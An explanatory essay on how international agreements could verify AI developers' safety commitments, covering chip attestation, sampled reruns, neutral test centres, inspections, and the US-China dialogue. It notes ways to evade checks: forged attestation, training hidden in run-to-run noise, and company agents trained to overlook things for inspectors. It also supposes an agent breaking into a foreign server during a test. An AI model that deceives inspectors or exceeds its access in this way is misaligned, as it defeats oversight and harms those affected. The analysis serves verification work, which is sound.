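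Attestation would give more detail. A chip with a built-in secret key could record a fingerprint of the model and program it had loaded, then sign the record with the key. Any later edit to the record would invalidate the signature. A developer could use two such records to show that it kept a promise to test before release, one from the promised test and a later one showing that the first customers used a model with the same fingerprint. A government acting alone would usually have to take the company's word that the test was run and that the tested model was the one released.

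A well-equipped state might extract the key and forge the records. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around both the on-chip features and the external devices until research has advanced a lot. Insecure chips might also need replacing, and 145,000 new H100s would cost about $4.5 billion at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give.

Inspectors could also rerun a sample of a site's recorded work on computers they trust. Suppose a company divides its records into 10,000 equal pieces, and 3 per cent of them disguise a secret training run as work for customers. If inspectors rerun 100 random pieces, the chance of including at least one disguised piece is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95 per cent. This takes 1 per cent of the site's computing, which would cost about $7 million for the site above at $2 per chip-hour. The calculation assumes that rerunning a disguised piece always exposes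 it. However, two honest runs can give slightly different results, and a company could try to hide secret training within that margin.

These methods are still in early trials. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is running H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and one rack is far smaller than a site with 145,000 chips.

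### Testing a model without handing it over

A foreign government cannot download the weights of a closed American model, and OpenAI will not send its weights to Beijing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides check and oversee. In the procedure described in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), the company's hardware produces cryptographic fingerprints while the company trains or runs its model. These fingerprints identify the data without revealing it. The company later brings the model to the neutral centre, where a computer confirms that it matches the fingerprints, and the inspectors bring their tests. Both sides examine the program that runs the tests, and only the agreed result leaves the building.

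An international centre would keep secret both the company's weights and the inspectors' questions, some of which may contain dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. The centre might also settle the dispute over CAISI's private benchmarks. If a neutral official had read the PortBench questions and judged them fair, DeepSeek could accept its score without seeing them.

The non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated how several organisations could inspect the same code and then run it on private data without revealing the data to each other. Methods like this can use confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data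 centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

Computing would probably be a small part of the cost, because testing a model takes much less computing than training it. Guards and hardware that two governments that distrust each other had both examined would cost more. The centre would also have some of the problems of ordinary testing, such as evaluation awareness and the need to check that customers get the model the inspectors tested.

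### Inspectors and interviews

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers rely on people. A state can recruit whistleblowers and gather intelligence alone, but it needs consent to interview a foreign company's staff. An agreement could require companies to let inspectors interview engineers without a manager present, and could bar companies from punishing anyone for what they said. Inspectors could ask two engineers separately who chose the questions for a test and who saw the results, then compare the answers.

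Interviewing staff is cheap and has precedents, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well it would work, since that depends on how well staff can lie. Staff who talk to inspectors are hardest to protect when their own government wants to hide the breach. In 2002, the UN Security Council tried to protect Iraqi scientists by letting inspectors take them and their families abroad for interviews.

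In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposed "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, work logs and code, but they could not change anything. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would have similar access, but the whole-lab inspectors would include people from a rival state.

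This is the strongest tool for checking process commitments, and it needs no new technology. Salary costs would be modest, but the company would have to reveal almost everything it knows.

An international body that could combine several tools would not need any one of them to be perfect. Suppose each of the six layers independently catches half of all breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest members. If the body treats any flag as a breach, it catches 98 per cent of breaches but also accuses 26 per cent of honest members. If it waits for flags from two layers, it catches 89 per cent of breaches and accuses 3 per cent of honest members.

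Only the three layers that rely on people could start soon. Using those alone, a body that waited for two flags before accusing a member would catch 50 per cent of breaches and accuse 0.7 per cent of honest members. The detection rate could be lower, because a state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens all three layers at once.

### Who inspects, and who believes them

Who inspects compliance with a treaty has usually depended on how many states signed it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015, using data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In bilateral treaties, states inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and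 watched what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

An institution carries out inspections in 47.4 per cent of cases under multilateral treaties, compared with 4.9 per cent under bilateral ones. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, 8 to 9 times as often as states that inspect each other.

These findings are preliminary and come from a two-day research event in April 2026. The whole dataset has 99 mechanisms, so the 4.9 per cent represents at most four cases, and a few more could change the comparison considerably. The figures also do not show that having an institution leads to more remote monitoring, because the IAEA tracks nuclear material and the CTBTO detects explosions, and both jobs suit instruments.

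An international body becomes more practical as more states take part. Two states can inspect each other fairly easily, but if 50 states all inspected one another, they would need 2,450 sets of inspections (50 × 49). A single secretariat could do the work with 50.

A secretariat's findings may also be easier to believe. If CAISI accuses DeepSeek, an official in Brazil has to consider that Washington may have wanted that result. A secretariat would apply the same test to American and Chinese companies, under rules members had agreed on before anyone knew the results. Members could also require it to publish favorable results as well as unfavorable ones, which would prevent the selective publication that makes national reports hard to interpret. Brazil would also get findings it could not produce itself.

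The accused state may still reject the finding. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Syria and Russia dismissed the report, but a year later the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. They would have been much less likely to do so based on an American report alone.

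Members' own satellites and sensors would remain useful. Some treaties forbid states to interfere with each other's use of such "national technical means" or to hide things from them. All 17 such clauses in the Uppsala data are in bilateral treaties, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that a multilateral AI treaty protect this kind of monitoring too.

### Access that proves compliance also exposes secrets

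The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to verify compliance can also reveal weaknesses. Daley applies their argument to AI. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may also learn a company's trade secrets.

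An AI data centre is large and visible, but the same chips may serve customers, an intelligence agency and a research team. An inspector who checked how a company used its chips might also learn how quickly the state could gather computing power, or how the company trains its best models. Daley adds that a rival could store the inspection data and learn more from it later with better software. A state worried about these risks would share less. Its rival would then have more doubts and a reason to ask for more access, which would look even more like spying.

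AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs, insiders take bribes and hackers break in. This is partly true, but a thief usually gets only some of what a company knows and risks being caught. An inspector with a staff pass could legally read nearly all of it and would also learn how the company protects itself.

AI Frontiers also argues that if inspectors could count nuclear warheads, they can check work logs. But under the New START treaty, the host country covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Reading a company's internal messages is more intrusive, because it can expose the kind of sensitive detail that the covers hid.

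Harack's neutral data centre is meant to provide such a cover for AI. Engineers can write a program that keeps only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector remembers what he sees. Daley would go further by letting the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but considers the approach unproven for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. Even a perfect system could not stop a rival from combining the results with satellite images and job advertisements.

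Some safety promises should be easier to check without exposing much about the company or its model. To confirm that a company ran a promised test before release, inspectors need the model's fingerprint, the name of the test, and the dates of the test and the release. They do not need to know how many chips the company has or how it trained the model. They would need to see more to judge whether the company ran the test well.

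### Who decides what is good enough

Daley's warning that politicians decide how much uncertainty to accept draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Suppose inspectors would catch a secret training run 80 per cent of the time. A state that cared only about its own gains and losses would cheat if

0.2 × gain from an undetected run > 0.8 × loss from getting caught

A developer with an 80 per cent chance of being caught would cheat if the gain from succeeding was more than four times the loss from being caught. Engineers can try to measure the chance of detection, but not how much a secret training run would be worth. A politician who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world may not be satisfied with a 99 per cent chance of detection, while one who expects rivals to catch up within months may think 80 per cent is enough.

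Daley wants the two sides to test real technical doubts before they start negotiating, so that opponents can't exploit those doubts as easily. Teams would try to defeat the monitoring under conditions both sides agreed on, disclose who funded them, and report their margins of error. Other teams would then repeat the work.

A precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions. It worked for two decades before states included some of its ideas in the test-ban treaty. Daley says AI will need much shorter cycles. Joint tests could at least stop politicians from exaggerating the technical problems, though politicians might still disagree about how much risk to accept.

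### Patrons, pay and ageing rules

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States has publicly accused several members of breaching it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not use these inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. An accuser may fear losing trade or aid, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so the suspect's government may be powerful enough to deter an accusation. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would make those two countries the first members of its governing council.

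Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. If the body monitored 100 sites, and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, inspectors would make about 52 unnecessary visits a year. These visits might be useful, because companies would get used to them and nobody would treat one as an accusation. But skipping a safety test causes no unusual computing activity, so the body could detect it automatically only if developers had to declare both their training runs and their tests.

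A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a breach. Inspectors would still not learn what was at the site, but other members would have a clear reason to act.

Hiring inspectors would also be difficult. Those at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. An AI body could pay more. Three hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, about 4 per cent of the estimated price of one 200 MW data centre.

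Governments might not want to pay an inspector more than a prime minister, but a levy on AI companies could cover the cost. The PCAOB, which inspected the Chinese auditors, gets most of its money from fees on listed companies and brokers. Higher pay would not completely stop inspectors from going easy on a company they hoped to work for later. AI could reduce the number of inspectors needed by searching a company's files. AI Frontiers suggests inspectors might use the company's own agents for this. That seems unwise, because the company could train its agents to overlook things.

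The rules could go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Treaty members can take longer than that to make even an uncontroversial change. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, but new entries covering such agents did not take effect in the convention's control lists until June 2020.

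Limits on computing would go out of date especially fast because, as Daley points out, a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer when it answers, without a new training run to declare. Scher and colleagues' draft would let a small council change the limits quickly, without asking every member, but a few governments could then loosen them when it suited them. A rule requiring developers to test every model before release should last longer, though the body would need to keep replacing the tests.

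### What already exists

The closest thing to a shared inspectorate is a network of national AI safety institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the European Union, but not China. Before that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Later rounds covered agents and more languages. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

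The network can check how a released model behaves, and members can find errors in one another's methods. The network has no right to enter a laboratory, see an unreleased model or read a company's test logs. A member can do these things only under its own laws or agreements.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks an International AI Agency could grow out of this network in five phases. The institutes would run their first tests of frontier models, develop the network, and agree on common safeguards at AI summits. They would then monitor whether members followed the safeguards, and finally try out data centre inspections. So far, governments have managed the first phase and part of the second.

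Belfield would encourage states to join by allowing only those with certified regulation to import advanced chips. That might persuade countries without a chip industry, but it would probably be less effective with China. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence because they were trying to develop their own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also thought that China was probably many years behind in chips, so being able to import them might still appeal to it.

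In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise AI research and a forum where governments discuss AI policy. Neither can inspect a company. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help countries cooperate on AI and share the benefits. Chinese officials did not propose giving it inspectors at the time. All of these bodies could help states agree on common definitions and tests, but none can verify a developer's process commitments.

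The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their official summaries are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

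A government can use the channel to share only what it already knows. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese server during a test, Washington might not be able to warn Beijing until OpenAI had found the breach and reported it. A warning could still help with verification, because Chinese officials could compare its dates and details with their own server logs. If they found a serious incident that Washington had never mentioned, they would have reason to doubt either Washington's honesty or its knowledge of what its companies were doing.

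Bessent also expects the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this. If they do share methods, each government could run the other's tests on its own companies' models, but neither could check that the other had done so. The governments planned the next exchange for November, but neither appears to have announced that it took place.

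President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and estimate that it would still be "limited" after five years of serious effort.

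The two presidents were due to meet again in December, for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They could make the channel more useful by agreeing on which incidents to report and how quickly. An inspectorate seems much less likely, because Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
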